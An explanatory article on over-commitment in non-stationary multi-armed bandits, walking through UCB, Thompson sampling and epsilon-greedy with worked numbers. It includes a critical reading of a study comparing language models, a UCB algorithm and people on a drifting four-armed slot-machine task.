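# Early over-commitment in bandits with changing rewards, and how algorithms, language models and people adapt

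## What is a bandit with changing rewards, and what counts as over-commitment?

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and learns about an option's reward only by choosing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The agent is like a gambler at a machine with several levers who does not know the odds on any of them. The problem goes back at least to 1933, when William R. Thompson proposed a way of dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial.

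A website with two banner ads, A and B, faces a bandit problem if it can show only one of them to each visitor. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses banner ads as a standard example. The site is the agent, each ad is an arm, and each visitor is a round. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an arm's mean reward is its click rate. The problem is difficult because the agent's choices determine which data it gets. If a visitor ignores ad A, the site never finds out whether they would have clicked on ad B.

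Suppose A has earned 6 clicks from 10 visitors and B has earned 1 click from 2, so their estimated means are 0.6 and 0.5. Showing A to the next visitor is exploitation, which means choosing the arm that currently looks best. Showing B is exploration. The site probably accepts a slightly lower chance of a click now, but B's estimate is based on only two visitors and could easily be wrong. The exploitation rate is the share of rounds in which the agent chooses the arm with the highest estimated mean.

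The click rates are fixed in the textbook version, called a stationary bandit, but change over time in a non-stationary one. Garivier and Moulines (2008) give the examples of a radio user looking for an empty channel and a news site whose readers' interest shifts from one story to another, in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*.

### How agents estimate and choose

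The rule that matters most for what follows is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed the standard version, which gives every arm a score:

score = estimated mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number in which the agent chose this arm. The square-root term is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries the arm and grows slowly while the agent plays other arms. After trying each arm once, the agent always plays the arm with the highest score.

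Suppose ad A gets a click in round 1 and ad B gets none in round 2. One possible continuation runs like this:

| Round | A: mean, tries, score | B: mean, tries, score | Agent plays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00, 1, 2.18 | 0.00, 1, 1.18 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00, 2, 2.05 | 0.00, 1, 1.48 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67, 3, 1.63 | 0.00, 1, 1.67 | B | 1 |
| 6 | 0.67, 3, 1.70 | 0.50, 2, 1.77 | B | 0 |
| 7 | 0.67, 3, 1.76 | 0.33, 3, 1.43 | A | – |

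In round 5 the agent plays B although B has never produced a click. B's bonus has grown from 1.18 to 1.67 while the agent was not playing it, and A's has fallen to 0.96 because the agent has tried A three times. The agent exploits in three of these five rounds, so its exploitation rate is 60%.

Epsilon-greedy is a cruder method. The agent plays the arm with the highest estimated mean in most rounds and, with a small probability ε, picks an arm at random. If ε stays constant, regret (the reward lost by not playing the best arm) grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so Auer and colleagues reduce ε over time in their stationary setting.

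Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being played therefore equals the probability, given the agent's evidence so far, that it is the best arm.

The delta rule updates reward estimates but doesn't determine which option to choose. It works as follows: new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error, where the error is the latest reward minus the old estimate. With a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of rewards so far, the estimate is the plain average of all of them. A fixed learning rate instead gives older rewards less and less weight. At a fixed rate of 0.1, for example, a single reward of 0 moves an estimate of 0.6 to 0.54.

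The choice rules behave very differently on the same evidence. In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has tried one arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, another 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. A greedy agent, which always exploits, will almost certainly play the 600-success arm forever. Epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally, so it gives the 400-success arm as many as the barely tested one, even though the 400-success arm is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling plays the 600-success arm about 82% of the time and the barely tested arm about 18%, and does not play the 400-success arm.

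### Regret, and what to compare an agent with

Regret is usually measured against the single best arm. Auer and colleagues define it as the expected loss from not always playing the arm with the highest mean, and they prove that under UCB it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that each arm's mean stays constant.

Once means move, "the best arm" may be a different arm in different rounds. Dynamic regret allows for this:

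dynamic regret = Σₜ (highest mean of any arm in round t − mean of the arm the agent chose in round t)

To see how much the choice of comparison matters, suppose ad A has a click rate of 0.6 for the first 100 visitors and 0.2 for the next 100, while ad B stays at 0.5 throughout. Over all 200 visitors, B is the best single ad, with 100 expected clicks.

| What the agent does | Expected clicks | Regret against best fixed arm | Dynamic regret |
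|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows A | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Always shows B | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Shows A, then switches to B at the change | 110 | −10 | 0 |

An agent that always chooses B has zero regret by the fixed-arm measure, even though it never adapts. Dynamic regret counts the ten lost clicks, and it is the usual measure in research on changing rewards.

The dynamic benchmark also has a flaw, because it can be impossible for any agent to match. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe an arm that pays off with probability 0.8 in every round, next to an arm whose success probability jumps at random between 0 and 1. Suppose a fresh coin flip sets the jumping arm's probability to 0 or 1 each round. No agent can predict the flip, so the best it can do is play the steady arm and collect an average of 0.8 per round. The dynamic benchmark is calculated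 as if each flip were known in advance, so it averages 0.9. Even an optimal agent therefore falls short of the benchmark by an average of 0.1 per round, however long it plays.

An arm that flips between 0 and 1 every round looks exactly like an arm with a fixed mean of 0.5. Liu and colleagues argue that the usual definition of "non-stationary" classifies such an arm as both stationary and non-stationary. The definition works well enough for the arms that matter here, which stay at one level for a while before changing.

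### Kinds of change

Rewards can change abruptly or gradually. An abrupt change happens at a breakpoint, a round at which the reward distributions change and then stay fixed until the next breakpoint. Everything the agent had learned about an affected arm immediately becomes outdated.

Under gradual change, old observations go stale by degrees. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used a task with four drifting arms, in which each arm's mean follows the formula

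next mean = 0.9836 × current mean + 0.0164 × 50 + random noise

Each arm's mean reward moves at random, with a weak pull towards 50. A mean that starts at 80 falls by about half a point in the first round on average, which is too little to notice in one noisy reward but enough to reorder the arms over a few dozen rounds. The drift rate is how far the mean moves per round.

What causes the change also matters. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) makes the standard distinction between rested arms, which change only when the agent plays them, like a machine that wears out with use, and restless arms, which change whatever the agent does, like a news story that loses its audience. There are also mixed cases. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) cites research in which the change depends on both which arm the agent plays and how long ago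 it last played that arm, as with a song that grows tiresome on repeat and recovers after a rest. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) covers rested and restless arms together when their rewards can only fall.

When arms are restless, an agent that has settled on one arm doesn't see changes in the arms it ignores. It would see every change if all arms were rested, because only the arm it plays could change. Most work on early commitment is about restless arms.

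### Over-commitment and its look-alikes

An agent over-commits when it stays with an arm longer than its evidence and the chance of change justify. The term comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that exploitation rates peaked near round 50 in both language models and a UCB algorithm, and suggested that both "over-commit to certain arms early on".

Under this definition, whether an agent has over-committed depends on what it has seen, not on what an outsider knows about the arms. It also depends on whether and how often the rewards change. If A has averaged 0.6 and B 0.4 over a thousand rounds, the agent has good reason to stay with A as long as rewards are fixed. But if the arms' rewards are reshuffled every fifty rounds, nearly all of that record is out of date.

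An agent can over-commit even when rewards don't change. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy agent on three arms with fixed mean rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, starting from an estimate of 0.5 for each. If the agent happens to try the 0.7 arm first and gets two successes, it keeps playing that arm, although two successes are too little evidence to rule out the others. Its estimate for that arm settles near 0.7 while its estimates for the untried arms stay at 0.5, so it never learns that both are better.

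An agent can also err by discounting its history too readily. In *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?*, Gulati, Wang and Au (2026) compared a version of Thompson sampling that relies on its full history with a variant that could lean on recent rewards as soon as they seemed to disagree with that history. Across 1,820 simulated stationary environments, the full-history agent lost an average of 0.012 per round and the variant lost 0.029. Nothing changed in those environments, so the variant lost more because it reacted to noise.

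An observer cannot tell over-commitment from good judgement by dynamic regret alone, as the coin-flip arm shows, or by the exploitation rate. The exploitation rate measures how often the agent chose the arm with the highest *estimated* mean, which may not be the best arm. The estimate also depends on which rounds are averaged. An average over all rounds and an average over the last twenty can favour different arms, so the same decision can count as exploitation under one and exploration under the other.

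In the two-ad example, an agent might still show A to 95 of every 100 visitors long after launch. At least three quite different situations would produce that figure.

A may still be the best ad even if its click rate has changed. If A's rate falls from 0.6 to 0.55 while B's stays at 0.5, the agent should keep choosing A. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) builds this idea into an algorithm that aims to restart exploration only after a "significant shift", roughly one in which the best arm switches and the difference in reward adds up to a large amount over time. When A is still best, a high exploitation rate is a sign of success, or at worst of luck, if the agent had good reason to check B and didn't.

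A's rate may have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. In this case the agent already has evidence of the drop, because it keeps showing A, but it responds slowly because of how it weighs past results. After 100 visitors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, A's average over the whole history is still about 0.53, which is higher than B's 0.5, although its average over the last 20 visitors is 0.2. Better use of the existing data would fix this without extra trials of B.

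B's average reward may instead have risen, say from 0.5 to 0.9, while A's stayed at 0.6. An agent that keeps choosing A sees the same rewards as before, so only trying B can reveal the problem, however the agent reweights A's results. This can happen with a restless arm but not a rested one, because a rested arm changes only when the agent chooses it.

An agent that occasionally tries every arm may still take a long time to correct an outdated estimate. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) gives an example for epsilon-greedy in which one arm always pays ½ and another pays 0 until about halfway through, then 1. The improved arm's average cannot pass ½ until the agent has collected more 1s from it than 0s. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the agent tries the neglected arm in about one round in twenty. If the change comes after 200 rounds,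 the agent has seen roughly 11 zeros from that arm, counting the compulsory first try, and needs about 220 more rounds to collect as many 1s. Raising ε helps the agent discover the change sooner but makes it spend more rounds on the worse arm before the change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no value of ε brings the worst-case dynamic regret below one eighth of the total number of rounds.

Whether an agent in that position is over-committed depends on what it could have known about the chance of change. Leaving B alone was reasonable if neglected ads almost never improve, even though it turned out badly, but the agent should have been checking B if such ads improve every few hundred visitors.

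## Who has been seen to over-commit early, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence that agents over-commit early when rewards drift comes mainly from one comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran language models and standard bandit algorithms on the four-armed drifting task and compared them with people who had played it in an earlier study. They found an early peak in exploitation, but it is far from certain that this was a mistake, because staying with the early leader was partly the right choice in this task.

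### The task and the players

The task comes from *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006), in which 14 people chose among four slot machines while in a brain scanner. Each payout is noisy, and the machines' mean payouts drift independently. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, a game lasts 300 rounds and the four means start at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each player gets one of three pre-generated reward sequences.

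The human data come from *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues, 2020), a study of how drugs that act on dopamine change people's choices. Its participants were 31 healthy men, mostly university students, who each earned €270 plus a bonus of €30–50 based on their points. Zhang and colleagues used only the placebo sessions.

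The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and V3 both with an instruction to answer without explanation and with an invitation to think out loud first. The other three are "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They ran o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with this reasoning turned up and with it turned down or off, and R1 in its only mode. Each of the 11 conditions had 15 runs. In every round, the model received a list of all its past choices and rewards. The runs date from March to August 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

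The main algorithm for comparison was a UCB agent that never forgets, because it uses the plain average of all past rewards. Unlike the standard version, its exploration bonus also depends on how much the arm's rewards have varied:

score = average reward + standard deviation of rewards × √(2 ln f(t) / n), where f(t) = 1 + t (ln t)²

As before, t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm.

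### What happened

Zhang and colleagues measured the exploitation rate over the first 10 rounds, the first 20, and so on up to 300. The language models' rates fluctuated widely and typically peaked near round 50. UCB's rate had a similar early peak, while people's rates stayed fairly stable. The table gives the rate over all 300 rounds and the total regret.

| Player | Regret (standard error) | Exploitation rate |
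|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1,504 (169) | 0.81 |
| People | 1,509 (125) | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,532 (247) | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 1,551 (172) | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 1,678 (217) | 0.80 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 1,804 (236) | 0.82 |
| UCB | 2,308 (135) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 2,473 (321) | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 2,551 (310) | 0.76 |
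| o3-mini, low thinking | 3,064 (433) | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 (314) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 (352) | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 (292) | 0.66 |

Regret here is the highest reward any arm would have given in a round minus the reward the player got. This is a little harsher than dynamic regret, which compares mean rewards, because even a player who always chose the arm with the highest mean would sometimes have got more from another arm.

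People tied for the lowest regret in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although Zhang and colleagues write that people consistently achieved the lowest. Gemini 2.0 Flash finished five points ahead of people when it wrote out its reasoning, and two other conditions finished within 50 points of them. People clearly beat UCB, by about 800 points or 2.7 per round, and they beat the models that answered without reasoning first by far more.

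The players that exploited least did worst. Regret was below 1,900 in all five language-model conditions with a higher exploitation rate than people's, and above 2,400 in all six with a lower rate. If the better five also peaked near round 50, the peak cannot have added much to their regret. Zhang and colleagues use regret to describe performance and don't try to trace it to particular habits, so their analysis doesn't show how many points anyone lost by committing early.

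Differences were small in a second experiment, which used two arms with fixed means and games of only ten rounds. People exploited in 89% of rounds, UCB in 91% and the language models in 84–96%, and the gaps in regret were about the size of a single bad choice. The four-armed task had drifting rewards, but it also had more arms and thirty times as many rounds, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether drift causes over-commitment.

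When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, with mean rewards still fixed, most of the language models explored for too long. In a model of how quickly exploration falls, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no decline. Only o3-mini over-committed early, cutting its exploration too soon and settling on arms that happened to lead at the start.

### What the choice model found

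To separate different reasons for leaving the leading arm, Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice model from earlier human research to every group:

chance of choosing an arm ∝ exp(β × [estimated mean + φ × uncertainty + ρ if it was the last arm chosen])

A lower β makes choices more random because the quantity in brackets affects them less. The uncertainty bonus φ measures directed exploration, and a positive value means the player seeks out arms it is unsure about. The repetition bonus ρ is what a player adds to an arm just for having chosen it last time.

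People's fitted values were β = 0.17, φ = 0.88 and ρ = 5.5. With that β, a person is about five times as likely to choose an arm as an otherwise equal arm with an estimated mean 10 points lower. Repeating the last choice is worth 5.5 points.

All 11 language-model conditions had a negative φ, from −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 to −10.5 for GPT-4o-mini thinking out loud. Thinking moved φ closer to zero in every pair of conditions except GPT-4o-mini's. The repetition bonus followed no consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people explore uncertain arms on purpose and that language models fail to do so effectively when rewards drift.

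The same fit gives UCB a φ of −10.0, which is a problem for that conclusion because UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty by design. In the two-armed task, the model correctly gave it a positive φ. The sign probably flips because the choice model gets its estimates from a Kalman filter, which tracks each arm's mean and the uncertainty around it. Zhang and colleagues set the filter to the task's own drift for every player, which amounts to assuming that every player knows how the arms move.

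UCB lacks this information. Suppose it tries an arm once, gets 20 points and doesn't choose it again. Its own average for that arm stays at 20, but the filter's estimate climbs back to about 35 within 42 rounds, and the filter's uncertainty grows the whole time. In the choice model, UCB then appears to avoid a fairly promising arm because the arm is uncertain, when the actual reason is an old bad result.

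A language model that relies on plain averages would get a negative φ for the same reason. A negative φ would therefore be consistent with the models treating rewards as fixed, but it would not show that they avoid uncertainty. The examples of model reasoning that Zhang and colleagues print do use plain averages over the whole history, but they all come from the two-armed task, where a plain average is the right calculation.

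How well the model predicts each group's choices is also revealing. The journal version's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* (2026) gives scores for players left out of the fitting. Converted into the typical probability that the model assigned to the choice a player actually made, they look like this:

| Player | Value only | Plus uncertainty | Plus repetition |
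|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| UCB | 42% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 90% | 90% |

Uncertainty barely helps to predict people's choices, but it makes the other three's choices highly predictable. Zhang and colleagues describe the basic language models as exploring more randomly than people because their β is lower. But a three-parameter model can predict these language models' choices at least 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with more random exploration.

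A simpler explanation is that these models mostly stayed with the arm they knew best. That arm is also the least uncertain, so a strongly negative φ amounts to a rule for staying with it. With GPT-4o-mini's fitted values, a long-neglected arm would need an estimated mean roughly 56 points higher than the familiar arm's to cancel its uncertainty penalty. For people, the same difference in uncertainty gives the neglected arm a bonus of about 6 points, which roughly offsets their preference for repeating a choice.

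This would also explain why the weakest players had the lowest exploitation rates. If a model stays with an arm after that arm's average has fallen below another's, those rounds count as exploration. So a low exploitation rate can be a sign of over-commitment.

The evidence for directed exploration in people is fairly weak too. Daw and colleagues found no support for an uncertainty bonus in their 14 participants, although 11 of them said they had sometimes tried other machines to find out which was paying best. In Zhang and colleagues' fit, people's φ is only 0.16, about one standard deviation from zero, when the model leaves out repetition, but 0.88 when it is included. Chakroun and colleagues found that their model worked best with terms for both repetition and directed exploration, and argue that leaving out repetition can hide directed exploration. That seems plausible, since a habit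 of repeating choices would offset a habit of checking neglected arms.

### Was the early commitment a mistake?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that UCB and the language models commit early by "assuming the rewards are fixed" and adjust only after enough evidence of change. This is slightly misleading for UCB, which never tests whether rewards have changed and switches arms only when another arm's score becomes higher.

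The bigger difficulty is that in this task there was good reason to keep choosing the early leader. The following figures are calculated from the parameters Zhang and colleagues state and are not their own results. One arm starts at 80, and its expected distance from 50 is multiplied by 0.9836 each round. Its expected lead over every other arm shrinks at the same rate, halving about every 42 rounds.

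| Round | Leader's expected mean | Leader's expected running average | Second arm's expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | 76 | 78 | 59 |
| 25 | 70 | 75 | 57 |
| 50 | 63 | 71 | 54 |
| 100 | 56 | 65 | 52 |

At round 50, the leader's expected mean is still 9 points above the second arm's. Despite random drift, the original leader is still the best of the four arms about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for an arm picked at random. Exploiting heavily for the first 50 rounds is therefore mostly a good choice, even for a player who knows exactly how the rewards drift.

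The paper's interpretation also has some support. A player who averages all past rewards overestimates the leader by about 7 points at round 50 and 9 points at round 100, so their estimates are out of date. By round 50, the second arm has overtaken the leader about one time in three, so it was sensible to exploit most of the time until then but worth checking other arms occasionally. The exploitation rate over the first 50 rounds can't show which players kept checking the right arms.

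These numbers depend on where the sequences started, which is unclear. Chakroun and colleagues used three sequences from Daw and colleagues and describe how the means drift, but their account of the task gives no starting values. The figures 20, 40, 60 and 80 also appear as editable defaults in Millisecond's commercial version of the task (Borchert, 2018). In a more recent study of the same task, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), each arm started at a random value between 1 and 100. The human sequences may therefore have started at other values. Zhang and colleagues have published their reward file, so anyone can check. If the arms started close together, the case for early loyalty would be weaker.

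Another discrepancy is that Zhang and colleagues give the variances of the reward noise and the drift as 4 and 2.8, while Chakroun and colleagues give them as 4² and 2.8², which makes 4 and 2.8 standard deviations. Borchert and the 2026 study also use them as standard deviations, so Chakroun and colleagues' original reading is almost certainly right, and the calculation above uses it. If 2.8 were a variance, the arms would drift more slowly and the leader would still be best at round 50 about 75% of the time.

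The mix-up affected the analysis but probably not the rewards, since the sequences already existed. Zhang and colleagues put the smaller numbers into the choice model, so the model's uncertainty about a neglected arm levels off at about 9 points instead of nearly 16. Correct values would change the size of the fitted bonuses, but probably not the contrast between people and the other players, because the error applies to every group.

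The consequences could be more serious for UCB. When an arm has given fewer than two rewards, Zhang and colleagues set its standard deviation to 2, the square root of 4. The true value is 4, so the arm's bonus is half what it should be. At round 50, an arm that returned 60 points on its only trial scores about 67 under their setting and 75 under the correct one. The leading arm's running average is about 71 at that point, before adding its own smaller bonus. The error alone could determine whether UCB returns to the second arm around round 50 or much later, so it may explain part of UCB's early commitment.

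### Other explanations for the early peak

People may have known more about the task than the language models did. The models were told in the prompt that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time", which could describe fixed rewards with noise just as well as drifting ones. It is less clear what the human participants were told. Zhang and colleagues write that participants were not told the full distribution of the drift, but they may still have known that there was some. In their description of the task, Chakroun and colleagues report what participants learned about payment but do not mention drift.

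Even without being told that the rewards drift, the participants could have learned it from experience. They practised the task before entering the scanner, and each played it in three sessions, one per drug condition. Because the order of the drugs varied, roughly two thirds of the placebo games came from men who had already played 300 or 600 rounds. Each language-model run started with no experience of the task. If people adapted better because they expected change, the experiment compares prior knowledge as much as it compares strategies. Running the models again with one extra sentence about drift would be an easy way to check.

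The timing of the peak also rests on only three reward sequences, although there were hundreds of games. If the leading arm happened to fall behind around round 50 in one or two of these sequences, many players would show a peak there. The standard errors don't capture this because they reflect differences between runs, not what would happen with other sequences. People played the same sequences without such a marked peak, so the sequences can't fully explain it, but they could still explain why it came near round 50 and not at round 30 or 90.

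Averaging may partly explain why people's average looks steadier. The standard deviation of φ across the 31 participants was 0.85, almost as large as the mean, while across runs of any one language model it was never above about 0.3. If each person over-commits at a different moment, the group average will look smooth, whereas fifteen runs of one model on three sequences are likely to rise and fall together. Individual curves would show whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues report only averages.

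According to their summary, language models explore more than people at the beginning and less towards the end, which seems to contradict the idea that the models commit too early. Both can be true if "the beginning" means roughly the first ten rounds, when a model is still trying each arm, and the model commits soon after.

The second half of the summary fits the data less well. Over the full 300 rounds, five language-model conditions explored less than people by the paper's measure, and six explored more. An exploitation rate computed over all rounds so far can fall after round 50 only if the player explores proportionally more in the later rounds than in the first 50. For instance, if UCB's rate had been 0.90 at round 50, its final rate of 0.70 would mean that it exploited in only 66% of the remaining rounds. Separate rates for rounds 1–50, 51–100 and so on would show when each player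 explored.

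## Why does a standard UCB agent stay with an early winner after rewards change?

A standard UCB agent estimates each arm's value from every reward that arm has ever given, and it tries an arm less often the worse that arm looks. Both properties work well while rewards stay fixed. After a change, old rewards keep the estimate for a declining favourite too high for too long, and the agent may miss an improvement in another arm because it rarely tries that arm.

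### How long an old average holds up

Suppose an agent has played an arm n times at a mean reward of a, and the arm now pays b. Leaving noise aside, its average after m more plays is (na + mb)/(n + m). The average reaches a lower threshold c, such as a rival arm's estimated mean, when

m = n(a − c)/(c − b)

Suppose an arm averages 0.7 over 500 plays, then its mean drops to 0.3 while a rival's mean is 0.5. The arm's overall average takes another 500 plays to fall to 0.5. If it had been played only 50 times before the change, this would take 50 plays, so the longer an arm has done well, the longer its decline takes to show. Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect belief inertia, meaning that old observations determine how the agent ranks the arms, and the agent may need a lot of new evidence to reverse that ranking.

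A small drop takes longer to show than a large one. The arm's average takes 2,000 plays to reach 0.5 if the arm falls to 0.45, 500 if it falls to 0.3, and 200 if it falls to 0. A greedy agent loses the same amount in each case, because 2,000 × 0.05, 500 × 0.2 and 200 × 0.5 all equal 100. If the game lasts long enough, the total loss is always n(a − c), so it depends on how long the arm was ahead and by how much, but not on how far it fell.

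UCB starts to react sooner than a greedy agent because it compares scores, and the arm with fewer tries has the larger bonus. Suppose ad A has had 500 tries at 0.7 while ad B pays a steady 0.5. UCB will have tried B about 99 times by then, and the two scores will be roughly level, since playing the arm with the higher score tends to bring that score down. When A's rate drops to 0.3, B's score soon moves ahead and the agent begins to switch back and forth. The UCB formula gives these figures if rewards have no noise:

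| Rounds since the drop | Plays of A | Plays of B | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 100 | 68 | 0.63 |
| 371 | 200 | 171 | 0.59 |
| 624 | 300 | 324 | 0.55 |
| 954 | 400 | 554 | 0.52 |
| 1,401 | 500 | 901 | 0.50 |

Like a greedy agent, UCB still plays A 500 times before the two averages meet, but it spreads those plays over 1,400 rounds. B is the better arm throughout, but all 901 plays of it during this period count as exploration because A still has the higher estimated mean. UCB's exploitation rate can therefore fall while it is adapting correctly, which may partly explain why the rate fell after the early peak in the drifting four-armed task.

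Garivier and Moulines simulated UCB in a 10,000-round game with three arms. Arm 1 gave a reward with probability 0.5 throughout, and arm 2 with probability 0.3. Arm 3's probability started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and went back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB moved to arm 3 soon after the rise, but took a very long time to return to arm 1 after the fall.

The averaging formula explains both. By round 3,000, UCB would have tried arm 3 only about 200 times, so about 50 rewards at the new rate were enough to raise its average above 0.5. By round 5,000, the arm had close to 2,000 rewards at 0.9. It would have taken more than 7,000 plays at 0.4 for its average to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

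A stale average does less harm when the new best arm gives as much reward as the old one used to. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, a set of lecture notes by Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), shows a UCB run in which all the reward moves from one arm to the other at the halfway point. UCB quickly corrected its estimate for the newly good arm but not for the old winner, and its regret climbed. Yet each arm had about half the plays by the end. If those shares cover the whole run, the agent must have spent most of the second half on the right arm, because the new arm's score could still beat the old winner's badly outdated average. In Garivier and Moulines's game, by contrast, arm 1 gave only 0.5 and had to beat an average that started well above 0.8.

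### How long an improvement can go unseen

Each play of a declining arm shortens the delay caused by averaging, but if a neglected arm improves, the agent gets no information about the change until it tries that arm again.

Suppose the leader's estimated mean is D higher than another arm's, and the agent has tried the other arm n times. If the leader's own bonus is small enough to ignore, the agent returns to the other arm when √(2 ln t / n) reaches D. Solving for t gives

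next try ≈ round exp(nD²/2)

With a gap of 0.5, the tries spread out like this:

| Tries so far | Next try near round | Wait for the one after that |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 20 rounds |
| 60 | 1,800 | 240 rounds |
| 80 | 22,000 | 2,900 rounds |
| 100 | 270,000 | 36,000 rounds |

Each try of the trailing arm comes at a round number about 13% higher than the last. If the arm improves just after its try at round 22,000, the agent can't detect the change until it tries the arm again almost 3,000 rounds later. These figures ignore the leader's own bonus, which makes the actual delays longer. If the leader has had all the other plays, accounting for its bonus moves the try at round 22,000 to about round 51,000.

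UCB tries arms that are close to the best one much more often than arms that are clearly worse. By round 22,000, the same approximation gives about 2,000 tries for an arm with a gap of 0.1, compared with 80 for an arm with a gap of 0.5. This makes sense when rewards are fixed, because it takes more data to separate two similar arms. But when arms are restless, it leaves the agent with the least evidence about the current rewards of the arms that used to be worst.

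Those arms can become the best ones in practice. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), which uses bandits to tune how groups of GPUs exchange data, gives the example of a poor setting that becomes the best one mid-run because of a routing change or another job on the same machines.

Once UCB tries an improved arm, it can switch to it quickly. Suppose the improved arm averaged 0.2 over its first 80 tries, the leader's average is 0.7, and the improved arm now gives a reward of 1 every time. The first new reward raises the improved arm's average by 0.010 and lowers its bonus by only 0.003. Its score rises, so the agent plays it again at once, and after about 133 plays in a row its average passes the leader's. Epsilon-greedy would have to collect those 133 rewards through random trials.

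### How a single change can trap an agent

Mendelson and Tadmor use belief inertia to build hard cases for each algorithm. They look for a history that leaves the algorithm in a vulnerable state, then change the rewards once.

Explore-then-commit is the easiest algorithm to exploit. It tries each of K arms m times, then plays the one with the highest average for the remaining rounds. Suppose one arm pays 1 and the others pay 0 during the trials, but as soon as the agent commits, that arm drops to 0 and another rises to 1. With two arms, ten tries of each and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 10 points during the trials and 980 afterwards. In general, the total loss, or regret, is at least T − m, where T is the number of rounds. This is at least (1 − 1/K)T, because the Km trials must fit within the T rounds. More trials do not help, since the change can come after they end.

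In the earlier example, where one arm's reward goes from 0 to 1 and its rival's is ½, epsilon-greedy loses at least T/8 because it tries the neglected arm at random at the same rate before and after the change, whatever the value of ε. Over equally long periods, these random tries are as likely to collect more 0s than 1s as the reverse, and the compulsory first try adds one more 0. At least half the time, the arm's average is therefore still below ½ when the second period ends.

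The trap for UCB exploits its readiness to follow up an improvement. Take two arms and 10,000 rounds, and let both arms pay 0 for the first 1,000 rounds. UCB divides its plays evenly, so each arm ends up with 500 tries and an average of 0. From round 1,001 on, A pays 1 and B pays 0.2. The scores are tied at that moment and the agent picks at random. If it picks A, it stays with A and loses nothing more. If it picks B, the scores develop as follows:

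| Plays of B since the change | B's average | B's bonus | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 9,000 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

B's first reward puts its score ahead by only 0.0002, which is enough for the agent to play B again. From then on, the rise in B's average always more than offsets its shrinking bonus. A's record of 500 zeros is out of date, but the agent could correct it only by trying A again. The agent loses 0.8 points in each of the remaining 9,000 rounds, or 7,200 in total. The unlucky pick has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is 3,600.

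The agent stays with B because B's new reward is at least as large as the bonus that both arms had at the change. The agent will stay with any arm that improves by this much, even if another arm has improved more. Mendelson and Tadmor choose the timing of the change and the size of B's reward to make the loss large, and prove that UCB's worst-case regret is at least 0.3(1 − 1/K)T whenever T exceeds 32K ln T. The factor 1 − 1/K is the chance of picking a wrong arm at the tie.

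The table uses a version of UCB that is given the length of the game, T, and has ln T in its bonus where the standard version has ln t. In the standard version, A's bonus keeps growing while the agent ignores it, so the agent must eventually return to A. Mendelson and Tadmor show that this growth doesn't improve the bound. By the retry formula, the agent wouldn't return to an arm with 500 tries and a gap of 0.2 until at least round 22,000, but this game ends at round 10,000.

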